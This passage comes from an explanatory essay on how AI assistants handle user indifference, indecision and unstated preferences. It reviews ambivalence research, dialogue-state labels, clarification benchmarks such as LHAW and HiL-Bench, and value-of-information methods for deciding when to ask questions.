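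Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues distinguish preferring neutrality from wanting to hear both sides. Someone who wants to hear both sides may end up with a strong opinion, but someone who prefers neutrality has decided to be neutral before hearing either. When that person says "I can see the case for both", it may be a settled position that more time or information might not change.

Their research is about attitudes, often political ones, which are very different from preferences about a retirement party. But people can also have social reasons to sound neutral about small matters. The user may be planning the evening in a group chat where half the office wants a party and the other half wants a dinner. "I'm happy with either" might then be tact, and the user might give the assistant a different answer in private.

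### Ambivalent people are easier to persuade

If the assistant asks a torn user a leading question, the answer may reflect the question more than the user's own views. Zemborain and Johar (2007), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence and Openness to Persuasion*, cite a study in which hospital workers with mixed feelings about low-fat diets were more persuaded than their colleagues by a message favouring such diets. Zemborain and Johar's own experiments tested whether the source of the message matters.

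In the first study, 77 students rated the good and bad qualities of Dennis Kucinich, a little-known candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. They then imagined hearing one piece of news about him, that he had won a peace prize or that he had changed his position on abortion to gain votes. The news came either from a friend at breakfast or from a radio programme. Finally, they rated Kucinich from −3 (dislike very much) to +3 (like very much).

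| Initial attitude | Source | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ambivalent | Friend | 1.08 | −1.56 |
| Highly ambivalent | Radio | 1.21 | −0.88 |
| Less ambivalent | Friend | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Less ambivalent | Radio | 0.28 | −0.88 |

The less ambivalent students discounted what they heard from a friend, while the highly ambivalent ones followed the news whatever its source. Zemborain and Johar propose that this happens because less ambivalent people check whether a source is reliable before they accept its message.

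It is less clear that the "highly ambivalent" students were torn. They knew very little about Kucinich, and the formula gives a fairly high score to weak impressions. A student who found him both "slightly positive" and "slightly negative" scored 5, above the median of 4 that divided the two groups. So the easily swayed students may have included many who had hardly formed an opinion.

In a second experiment, some students answered questions about their best friend before giving their own view on gay and lesbian people serving in the military. Less ambivalent students agreed more closely with their friend's presumed view after thinking about the friend, while highly ambivalent students agreed about equally whether or not they had thought about the friend first. Only 50 of the original 151 participants returned for this experiment, and many experiments that rely on such subtle reminders have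 failed to replicate.

The first experiment's result is relevant to an assistant whether those students were conflicted or barely informed, because a user can be either. If the assistant writes, "Most people prefer a party for these occasions. Shall I book one?" and the user agrees, that is weak evidence that the user preferred the party before reading the message. Schneider and Schwarz note that people sometimes deal with ambivalence by considering only the good or only the bad when a decision matters little to them personally. A single argument for the party makes this easy. A user who already had a firm view would be more likely to object.

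### "dontcare" and "none"

Before language models could follow a whole conversation, engineers had to turn replies like these into labels. In the 2010s, a typical booking system kept a *dialogue state*, a form-like record with a *slot* for each thing the user could specify, such as the area, the food or the price range. Researchers trained and tested such systems on collections of labelled conversations. DSTC2 (the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge, 2014) used telephone calls about restaurants in Cambridge. MultiWOZ (2018) contained about 10,000 typed conversations that also covered hotels, trains and taxis.

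Both collections distinguished indifference from silence. The label for the area slot was "dontcare" if a caller said that any part of town would do, and "none" if nobody had mentioned the area. The system could usefully ask about an area marked "none", but asking about one marked "dontcare" would waste the caller's time.

TRADE, a model that Wu, Madotto and colleagues published in 2019, had a separate component for this distinction. At each turn, the model read the conversation so far and generated a possible value for every slot, such as "cheap" for the price range, partly by copying words from the conversation. A small classifier called a *gate* then gave each slot probabilities for "use the generated value", "dontcare" and "none". If "dontcare" or "none" was the most probable, the model discarded the generated value and entered that label instead.

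Suppose a caller told such a system, "I haven't decided how much to spend." The gate would have to classify this reply as one of its three options. Under "none", the system would treat the price as unmentioned and might ask the same question again. Under "dontcare", it would stop asking and might book somewhere far too expensive. With either label, the system would search at all prices, which is sensible while the caller is still looking but not when the system is about to book.

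The way researchers collected the conversations helps explain why there was no label for indecision. Most of the users were paid participants following written instructions, for example to find a cheap restaurant in the north of the city. They were not making plans for themselves, so they had little to be undecided about. When they changed their minds, it was often because the instructions told them to try something else if the first search failed. The labels also served as search terms for a database, and an undecided price provides no search term. Finally, researchers scored a model by whether every slot matched the correct label, which assumes that each slot has exactly one correct label.

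Even the labels that did exist were unreliable. For MultiWOZ 2.1 (2019), Eric, Goel and colleagues had the conversations relabelled, which changed over 32% of the state labels across 40% of the turns. MultiWOZ 2.2 (2020) corrected errors in another 17.3% of utterances. These figures cover errors of every kind, including misspelt names and values entered a turn too late, so they don't measure how often annotators confused indifference with silence. A guest who says a hotel "doesn't need to have parking" is probably indifferent to it, but an annotator might write "no", as if the guest wanted a hotel without parking. If an annotator missed a casual "anywhere's fine", the slot would stay at "none", and a model trained on that label would learn to treat a clear statement of indifference as silence.

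Assistants built on large language models have replaced most of these systems. They read the conversation as text and, when they need to book something, fill in the fields that the booking service requires. They can note that the user is torn between a dinner and a party, but the booking form may have only an optional field for the type of event. A blank field can mean that the user didn't mention the type, doesn't care or hasn't decided, so the distinction is lost unless the assistant records it somewhere else.

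### When people would rather flip a coin

Some researchers did record indecision as a separate answer. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) were interested in AI systems that learn how to make moral decisions from people's preferences. They asked people in the United States which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. Some participants had to name a patient, and others could choose "flip a coin" instead.

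In the first study, each group had about 60 people and answered the same 15 questions. Those who had to name a patient chose the more popular of the two 83% of the time. Those who could flip a coin cast 581 votes for the more popular patient and 74 for the other, and flipped 275 times. If researchers ignore the coin flips, the more popular patient gets 89% of the votes, which is higher than the 83% among people who had to choose. If they count each flip as half a vote for each patient, as would make sense for people who were indifferent, the share is 77%, which is lower.

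Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. On one question, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did, while 54 of the 60 people without that option chose the same patient. Nearly everyone who flipped on that question must have been leaning toward that patient. They did not see the patients as exactly equal, but presumably didn't think the difference should decide who got the kidney.

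McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that resembles the small-improvement test. Two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other four. When people have to choose, the great majority give the kidney to the patient who drinks less, so a tiny advantage decides the choice, as it would for someone who was otherwise indifferent, but most people flip a coin when they are allowed to. The result of the test can therefore depend on whether people are allowed to leave the choice open, even if their attitude to the patients is the same.

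The second study examined why people flip a coin. Each participant answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients. Of the 132 people who could flip a coin, 26 never did, which left 106. The researchers fitted five explanations to half of each person's answers and checked them against the other half.

| Model | The person flips the coin when | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | The patients are almost equally good candidates overall | 29 |
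| Max-U | Both are strong candidates | 22 |
| Max-δ | One is a much better candidate than the other | 11 |
| Min-U | Both are weak candidates | 8 |
| Dom | Neither is better in every respect | 0 |

For the other 36 people, a comparison method did best: a neural network for 30, a standard choice model for 5 and random guessing for 1. A neural network can fit complicated patterns but does not explain them.

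Each of the five models assigns every patient a value based on the three characteristics, and gives each possible answer a score S. The probability of an answer is e^S divided by the sum of e^S over all three answers. In Min-δ, the score for naming a patient is that patient's value minus the other's, and the score for the coin is a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 2 and the patients have equal values, the model predicts that the person flips the coin about 79% of the time. If one patient's value is higher by 4, this falls to about 12%.

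The failure of Dom, the model of conflict, does not show that people are rarely undecided because of competing considerations. In its simplest form, Dom predicts that people flip whenever each patient has some advantage, even if one is 30 years younger and the other drinks a little less. Few people are that hesitant. The user in the earlier example had narrowed the weight on intimacy to between 0.4 and 0.6 and was undecided only between evenings that scored about the same overall. That user was conflicted, but their answers would look like the ones Min-δ predicts.

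None of the models fitted very well, either. For a typical participant, Min-δ assigned the answers in the second half a geometric mean probability of about 43%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The neural network did slightly worse than guessing for the typical participant, although it was the best method for more people than any other. Twenty answers are not many to learn from, and nobody asked the participants why they flipped. The choices about kidneys were also hypothetical, so unlike the people who paid to postpone a choice, these participants gave up nothing by avoiding one.

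McElfresh and colleagues mention that people may also flip a coin because it seems fairer or because they don't want to be responsible for the result. Our user is unlikely to worry about being fair to the venues, but might worry about being blamed if colleagues complain about the evening afterwards. If the user says "just flip a coin" because both evenings would be lovely, the assistant can book either. If they say it to avoid blame, they may well have a preference, and the assistant could offer to let the guests choose.

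## Benchmarks that remove details from complete tasks

Researchers can test how AI agents handle underspecified requests by taking a task with complete instructions, deleting a detail, and seeing whether the agent fails, guesses or asks. They can check the agent's response against the deleted detail, so they don't need to ask real users what they left out.

Suppose the complete request was "Book a quiet dinner with vegetarian food for about 20 people, under £1,000." A researcher deletes "with vegetarian food" and gives the rest to an agent. If the agent books a steakhouse, it fails the task. If it asks about diets, a language model that can see the complete request acts as a *simulated user* and replies that the food should be vegetarian.

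*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes details from half of its tasks, then counts an agent as right to ask on those and wrong to ask on the others. But the complete request above still doesn't mention napkins, so it is complete only in the sense that it contains everything the grader will check.

### How LHAW chooses what to delete

*LHAW*, which researchers at Scale AI published in February 2026, applies this design to long tasks from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code, and MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use various software tools.

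A language model first splits each task's instructions into segments and sorts them into four dimensions. A *goal* is what to produce, and "Write the summary" lacks one because it doesn't say what the summary is about. A *constraint* is a rule or limit, such as the budget missing from "Book a reasonable flight". An *input* is a source, such as the dataset to use. *Context* is background knowledge, such as who "the team" is in "Send the report to the team".

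The model also gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. Together they give

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

In a payroll task, using the wrong attendance file ruins the result, so the file name has a criticality of 1. The agent might find the file by listing the folder, so its guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 0.5. A value that makes only a cosmetic difference has a criticality of 0, so its priority is 0 no matter how hard it is to guess.

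Napkin colour would probably get a 0, so this score is the closest LHAW comes to identifying details the user doesn't care about. But a language model produces the score by estimating what would make the task fail, sometimes with access to the grader's checkpoints, and nobody asked users whether the detail mattered.

The researchers tried deleting segments of the instructions, replacing them with vague words, and replacing them with generic ones. In one task, the full instructions tell the agent to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue and give the exact colour code. The shortened instructions only tell it to change the background colour, and the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". The published benchmark uses deletion, removing one or two segments at a time.

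### Labels from repeated trials

LHAW labels each shortened task, or *variant*, by running an agent on it several times. Each run ends in a terminal state, which records the checkpoints the agent passed and failed. The table shows the labels for 233 variants made from 13 TheAgentCompany tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent.

| Label | What happened in the trials | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | The agent never succeeded | 146 |
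| Divergent | The agent succeeded at least once, and the terminal states differed | 54 |
| Benign | The agent succeeded every time, with the same terminal state | 15 |
| New task | The agent never succeeded by the original standard, but always reached the same result, and that result completes the task as now worded | 18 |

Gemini 3 Flash also judges the last label. If the age range is removed from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", an agent that lists all users has fulfilled the new request. The researchers discard such variants.

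When the researchers replaced details with vague words instead of deleting them, 173 variants were outcome-critical and only 5 were benign. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail entirely may make the gap easier to notice.

The labels are also somewhat noisy, because they rest on three runs. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each run, it will fail all three about 34% of the time, and the variant will look outcome-critical. Some of the office tasks were too hard even with complete instructions. Gemini 3 Flash had solved the original task in at least one of three runs for only 63% of the 40 outcome-critical office variants in the published benchmark. So some of the failures probably had little to do with the deleted detail.

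### What agents lost and recovered on MCP-Atlas

The MCP-Atlas results are easier to interpret, because the researchers used only tasks that three leading models could solve with complete instructions. The five models tested were among the strongest available in February 2026 but have since been overtaken. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three runs. The "can ask" columns add the reported gain from access to a simulated user.

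| Model | Complete task | One segment removed | One removed, can ask | Two removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Every model's score fell by at least 39 percentage points when even one segment was removed, and asking questions recovered only part of the loss. These figures don't measure how often a missing detail ruins an ordinary request, because the researchers deliberately chose 50 outcome-critical variants, 30 divergent ones and 20 benign ones. Most of the loss came from the outcome-critical variants. Opus 4.5 solved 14% of these without asking and 70% with asking. It solved 90% of the benign variants without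 asking and 100% with asking.

The agents' instructions also said that the task might lack critical information, that they should ask the user for missing details, and that a grader would look for exact answers. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%.

How often a model asks for clarification varies a lot with the set-up. On the TheAgentCompany variants, *LHAW* reports that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a follow-up that uses some of the same variants, reports 52%, 23% and 0% for the same three models.

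Agents did respond to how busy the user seemed. Over 300 runs, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. It asked most often about outcome-critical variants with the waiting user (0.99 times per run) and least often about benign variants with the busy executive (0.22). This is roughly what one would want if an assistant should ask only when the value of information (how much learning something before acting improves the expected outcome) justifies the interruption.

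### Research agents that rarely ask

In their October 2026 study, Wen and colleagues gave deep research agents no such hint. They took queries from three research benchmarks and removed limits on scope, replaced technical terms with generic words, removed preferences about the answer, or did all three. They modelled these changes on rewritten queries they had collected from three researchers. A language model then scored each answer against the grading criteria for the complete query.

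The agents' behaviour fell into three categories. An agent could *ask* the user, *assume* something and say so, or carry on *unaware*, with no sign that it had noticed a gap. The table shows the percentage of runs in each category when the query was missing all three kinds of information, given as a range across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
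| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

The scores of these answers fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. The agents often answered a different question, though they cited evidence no less accurately. One query was about nebulised tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another query was about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema. When the query no longer mentioned severity, DR Tulu still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score.

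In three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more than agents that overlooked the missing details. Wen and colleagues suggest that the overlooked gaps may have been mild and that agents could fill them correctly anyway, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful.

Removing preferences usually lowered scores less than removing scope or terminology, and the drop was often too small to distinguish from chance. Scores depend on the grading criteria, so a smaller drop doesn't mean that users care less about their preferences. If the criteria mostly concern the content of the answer, an agent loses few points for ignoring the format the user wanted. On one benchmark, only 27 of the 500 queries stated a preference that the researchers could remove.

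### HiL-Bench

Most of the gaps in Scale AI's HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, come to light once the agent has begun to work, whereas in LHAW and the deep research study the gap is there from the start. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, describe 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database questions written for SQL, a query language. Human annotators put three to five *blockers* into each task. A blocker is missing information (42%), an ambiguous request (36%) or a contradiction (22%). For example, one database question asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop has to be.

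The agent can ask questions of a tool that stands in for a colleague. If the agent asks about a blocker, the tool returns the recorded answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". The percentages below are again for success in at least one of three runs.

| Model | SQL, all answers given | SQL, must ask | Code, all answers given | Code, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
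| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The drop is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent that resolved each of four blockers 80% of the time, independently, would resolve all four only 41% of the time. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report *Ask-F1*, which combines recall R (the share of blockers the agent asked about) with precision P (the share of its questions that targeted a blocker):

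Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that uncovers four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, with 57.5%. When it had only the task description and could not look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

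Newer models have scored higher on HiL-Bench than any model in the original tests did when it had to ask. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra third with 65.32. Both scores are higher than the original results whether they are pass rates or Ask-F1.

### What "benign" and "divergent" measure

Scale AI's announcement of *LHAW* defines a variant as "benign" if agents reliably succeed despite the missing information, which doesn't mean that the user has no preference about it. In one sample record, the original request is for a job description for a new graduate software engineer. The variant asks only for a job description and is labeled "benign", although a description of a cook's job would have been useless to the user. The agents presumably worked out which job was meant from the rest of the task.

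A variant can also be benign because any value would pass. A terminal state records checkpoints, not the agent's choices. If no checkpoint concerns napkins, a run with white napkins and a run with cream ones end in the same terminal state. This is closer to user indifference, though it shows only that the grader doesn't check the colour. Researchers could partly separate the two cases by comparing successful runs. If the agent used the same value every time, it may have inferred it. If the values varied, the grader accepts any of them.

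"Divergent" has the opposite problem, because it can describe a detail the user does not care about. Suppose the grader accepts only sky blue for the spreadsheet headers, and the agent picks sky blue in one run and grey in two. The user might have been happy with any colour that left the text readable. An agent can also book the dinner in every run, showing no variation, even if the user is torn between the dinner and the party. Variation depends on the agent's tendencies as well as the request, so it is poor evidence of how much the user cares.

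An agent can succeed without knowing what the user wanted. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites for a user, reviewed 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, the request still had at least two readings that required different choices when the agent made its selection, so the agent had guessed correctly. In three other runs, the agent either had evidence for one reading or chose an item that suited every reading.

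### Every deleted detail has an answer

The original task supplies a definite value for every deleted detail, so the simulated user always has a preference it hasn't stated and is never undecided. In the running example, these benchmarks can test cases like the vegetarian food but not cases like the choice between a dinner and a party.

HiL-Bench requires every blocker to have a single, unambiguous resolution, and it bars annotators from using trivial questions, such as whether an error message should have an emoji. The first requirement excludes details the user hasn't decided, and the second excludes many that the user doesn't care about. For example, one database question refers to the "early days of the platform". A real analyst might want to see the data before deciding whether that means the first month or the first two years, but the annotators have to record one exact answer.

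The contradictions in HiL-Bench look more like conflict. One software task has a requirement to keep the information in web links that shows where a visitor came from, and another to remove it. A user could well be torn between these aims, but here too the annotators have recorded which requirement takes priority, so the agent only has to ask.

LHAW's "new task" label removes other relevant cases. If "quiet dinner" is deleted from the venue request, "Book a venue for a retirement evening" is still a workable task. If an agent booked the same bar with a band in every run, the judge could reasonably decide that it had completed the task as worded, and the researchers would discard the variant. Such cases matter because users are most likely to lose a decision they wanted to make when the assistant can finish the job without asking.

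Wen and colleagues' variants come closer to real requests, at least in wording. When they showed GPT-4o pairs of queries, one written by a person and one shortened by a model, it identified which was which 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, where guessing would give 50%. But the deletion design assumes that people had the final query in mind from the start, and the collected queries don't show whether they did.

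### What the simulated user says about everything else

When an agent asks about something the researchers didn't delete, LHAW's simulated user tells it to use its best judgement. An agent that takes this literally will conclude that the user doesn't care about any detail outside the deleted segments and would accept any sensible choice. A real user asked "dinner or party?" might say "I keep going back and forth", but the simulated user can't say that it hasn't decided.

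On MCP-Atlas, the researchers changed the instructions so that the simulated user says it isn't sure or can't remember. This sounds more like indecision, but it still means that the original task contains no answer. In HiL-Bench, the reply would be "irrelevant question". An agent trained or tested on these replies could learn to treat the same gap as permission to choose, a lapse of memory or its own mistake, although none of the replies indicates whether the user cares.

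In *AM-Bench* (2026), another benchmark that removes details, one agent asked which company's transactions it should find, then requested the output format or sort key "if predefined". That wording makes it easier for a user to answer honestly that they had never thought about the format, and the agent could then choose one or show them a sample.

### Why researchers build benchmarks this way

The Scale AI researchers have good reasons for these choices. They wanted to define missing information by what happens when an agent acts, because judging a gap from the wording alone relies on intuition about language. They also had long office and coding tasks in mind, where each question interrupts a person's work and may delay the agent. *LHAW* leaves out requests with several valid readings, which its researchers associate with eliciting preferences, and lists this exclusion as a limitation.

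Trinh and colleagues kept the replies strict so that the same question would get the same answer every time and differences in score would come from the agents. A simulated user with more freedom may invent details. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-using agents with simulated users of different characters, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year was meant. All four characters named 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

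Removing details from complete tasks is a good way to test whether an agent notices that it lacks information the user has already settled, and whether it can obtain that information. Researchers know exactly what is missing, so they can run the same task with and without it to measure how much the omission hurts performance. HiL-Bench also makes it harder to pass by luck, because it includes only tasks that agents passed at most 5% of the time without asking. An agent that does well on these tests should be less likely to book a steakhouse for vegetarian guests when the user hasn't mentioned their diet.

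To cover the other cases, researchers would have to record the user's attitude to each missing detail as well as its value. The simulated user could then say that any napkins are fine but that it hasn't decided between the dinner and the party. The grader would accept napkins of any colour, but would fail an agent that booked the dinner or the party without the user's approval.

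## Assistants trained to ask about hidden details

Researchers can also train an assistant on requests with details deleted. Because the deleted details are known, the training program can reward the assistant for questions that recover them. But some details matter more than others, and every question takes up the user's time. To weigh a detail's importance against that time, researchers use the *value of information*, which the decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer described in 1961.

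### What a question is worth

An answer helps only if it leads the assistant to do something better than it would have done anyway. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for assistants built on language models:

1. Give each thing the user might want a probability.
2. For each available action, average how well it would suit the user across those possibilities. The highest average is V(now), the value of acting at once.
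3. For each answer the user might give, update the probabilities and find the best action again. The average of these best values, weighted by how likely each answer is, is V(after).
4. The value of the question is V(after) − V(now).

The assistant picks the question with the highest value and asks it if that value exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose the user wants the retirement evening on a particular day but forgot to say which, and the assistant thinks Friday and Saturday are equally likely. Booking the right day is worth 1 and booking the wrong day is worth 0, so either booking is worth 0.5 on average, which is V(now). Once the user has answered, the assistant books the right day, so V(after) is 1 and the question is worth 0.5. If the assistant were 90% sure of Friday, V(now) would be 0.9 and the question would be worth 0.1. If asking a question subtracts 0.2, the assistant should ask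 in the first case but not in the second.

The value of a question depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. Dong and colleagues use a guessing game in which naming the right animal is worth 1 and making the right medical diagnosis is worth 10. At the same level of uncertainty, a question about the diagnosis is worth ten times as much as one about the animal.

A question is worth less if the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account. When users could easily correct its answers, it often calculated that a question would add nothing. On household planning tasks, where it could not rely on corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked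 roughly five times as many questions.

### The same calculation for napkins and parties

The user has a preference about the day. If they don't care whether the napkins are white or cream, either colour is worth 1 before and after the assistant asks, so the question is worth 0.

The choice between the dinner and the party is harder to score, because the user doesn't yet prefer either. We can assume that they will eventually favour one, with even odds, and that booking that one is worth 1. If the assistant asks and the user says "I don't know," the odds are still even. Either booking is worth 0.5 on average both before and after the question, so this question is worth 0 too.

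| Detail | User's attitude | Best choice now | Best choice after the answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday or Saturday | Unstated preference | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| White or cream napkins | Indifference | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dinner or party | Unsettled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The value of a question therefore separates an unstated preference from indifference and indecision, but it doesn't separate those two from each other. An assistant that relies on this number alone will order the napkins and book the dinner without asking, although the user stands to lose nothing with the napkins and half the possible value of the evening with the dinner.

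In practice the assistant doesn't know which row of the table applies. If it thinks the user has an unstated preference with probability p, and that either evening is equally likely to be the preferred one, the question is worth 0.5p. A possible preference is then the only reason to ask. The reply might also reveal that the user is undecided, but this has no value if the assistant can only book one evening or the other.

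The question gains value if the assistant can do something other than book at once. Suppose indifference and indecision are equally likely, and the assistant can hold both venues until the user decides, which lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1. Booking at once is worth 0.75 on average, and holding both is worth 0.9. After asking, the assistant would book for an indifferent user (worth 1) and hold both for an undecided one (worth 0.9), which averages 0.95. The question is now worth 0.05, and this small gain comes entirely from telling indifference and indecision apart. Being able to show the user some options could also give the question value.

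The value of asking about an unstated preference also depends on the available actions. If a restaurant would please the guests equally whether or not any were vegetarian, the assistant could book it without asking about diets.

Some assistants choose questions by how much the answer would reduce their uncertainty, regardless of whether it would change what they do. A user who doesn't care about napkin colour might name either one if asked, so such an assistant could rate a question about the colour as highly as one about the day. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise this approach because it can favour questions that are irrelevant to the task.

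### Image agents with an editable graph

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) combined uncertainty with importance in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*. Their agents ask questions before generating a picture, and keep a *belief graph* of the objects the picture might contain, their attributes and the relations between them. Each attribute has an importance score from 0 to 1 and a set of possible values, each with a probability. The user can see and edit the graph.

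To choose its next question about an attribute, one of the three agents scores each attribute by multiplying four numbers: the importance of the object, the importance of the attribute, the probability that the object appears, and the *entropy* of the possible values, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. In one example, a dog in a coat chases a rabbit. The rabbit's expression has an importance of 0.5 and is probably "scared" (0.8), with 0.1 each for "determined" and "playful". Its entropy is 0.92 bits, so importance times entropy is 0.46. The style of the coat has an importance of 0.6 and five possible values with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its entropy is 2.17 bits, so the same product is 1.30. If both objects are equally important and certain to appear, the agent asks about the coat first.

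An importance of zero makes this score zero, so the agent would never ask an indifferent user about napkins. The question of dinner or party would score highly, because the detail is important and both answers are equally likely. But the graph would look the same if the user had decided on a party and hadn't said so. The graph's probabilities describe the agent's uncertainty, and it has no separate entry for the user's uncertainty.

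The agent asks multiple-choice questions, and one sample question about a rabbit's colour includes "unknown" as an option. After the user answers, the agent gives that answer a probability of 1 and sets the attribute's importance to 0 so that it won't ask again. By that rule, a user who picked "unknown" because they hadn't decided would not be asked about the colour again, just like a user who picked "black".

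In more than 80% of cases, raters comparing the results with a target picture chose an image from one of the three agents as the best, rather than an image made without questions. The agent that did best on most measures chose its questions using the conversation and a list of principles for good questions, not the graph. Hahn and colleagues found that a second agent, which used the graph, relied too heavily on the importance scores and asked worse questions when these were wrong.

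These agents follow written instructions and fixed rules. M R and colleagues instead trained a model to ask better questions by rewarding it for the hidden details that the answers revealed, and then had people use it.

### Rewarding the assistant for what it recovers

M R and colleagues started with long, human-written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into single facts and gave each fact an importance weight from 0 to 1 and a yes/no check, such as "Is the background a blue sky?" They kept the 479 descriptions that yielded at least 20 facts, using 290 to train the model, 111 to choose between versions of it and 78 to test it.

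For each description, the program hid between 1 and 15 facts, and was more likely to hide those with higher weights. A language model then rewrote the remaining facts as a short request. One request described a yellow caution sign on a pole, with two birds on a nearby light pole. It left out eight facts, including the black horse and buggy on the sign (weight 0.9), the blue sky (0.7) and a tree (0.5).

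The assistant sees only the request. It asks questions one at a time and then writes a full description for an image generator. M R and colleagues give a simulated user the original description and instruct it to answer each question with a single fact, volunteer nothing and, if a question is too open, reply, "Ask me about one specific thing." It doesn't always comply. When they checked its answers to the trained models, 20% to 31% gave two or more hidden facts, though it rarely volunteered any that the assistant hadn't asked about. Another language model checks which hidden facts appear in the assistant's description. The *recovered utility* is

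u = (total weight of the hidden facts recovered) / (total weight of all the hidden facts).

The eight hidden facts about the caution sign have a total weight of 5.4. An assistant that recovered only the horse and buggy and the blue sky would score 1.6/5.4, or about 30%. If every fact counted equally, it would score 2/8, or 25%.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In each training step, it attempted eight requests 32 times each and was allowed one question per hidden fact. The program compared each attempt's score with the average for the same request, then adjusted the model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Facts that the assistant could guess on every attempt also raised the average, so guessing them did little to lift an attempt above it.

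What the assistant could recover without asking is fixed for each request, so raising the final score raises the total value of its questions, as long as it also writes good descriptions. Nobody calculates the value of individual questions during this process.

M R and colleagues trained one version with a patient simulated user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient simulated user, who had about a 35% chance of answering five or fewer of ten questions.

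### How much the training helped

With one question per hidden fact and a patient user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden facts on the test requests. The version trained with patient users recovered 78.2%, an adjusted gain of 50.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43.8 to 57.3), and the other version recovered 76.4%. Without any questions, the three models recovered 14.8%, 13.6% and 18.2%, in that order. The trained models were hardly better at guessing, so most of the improvement came from asking questions and using the answers.

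The trained models were less good at deciding when to stop asking. When they could choose how many questions to ask, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Training with impatient users didn't help the model handle them. That version recovered 65.9% with impatient users, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people, who each completed six sessions, for a total of 456. In each session, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote its description, and the image generator produced one picture. Half the sessions used the untrained model and half used the version trained with patient users. The researchers departed slightly from their preregistered plan by lowering the minimum completion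 time, which kept three more people in the study.

They measured similarity by turning texts and images into lists of numbers and comparing the lists, where 1 is a perfect match. The gain is how much closer the result was to the original than the participant's first prompt was.

| Average per session | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity to the original description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
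| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words of questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |

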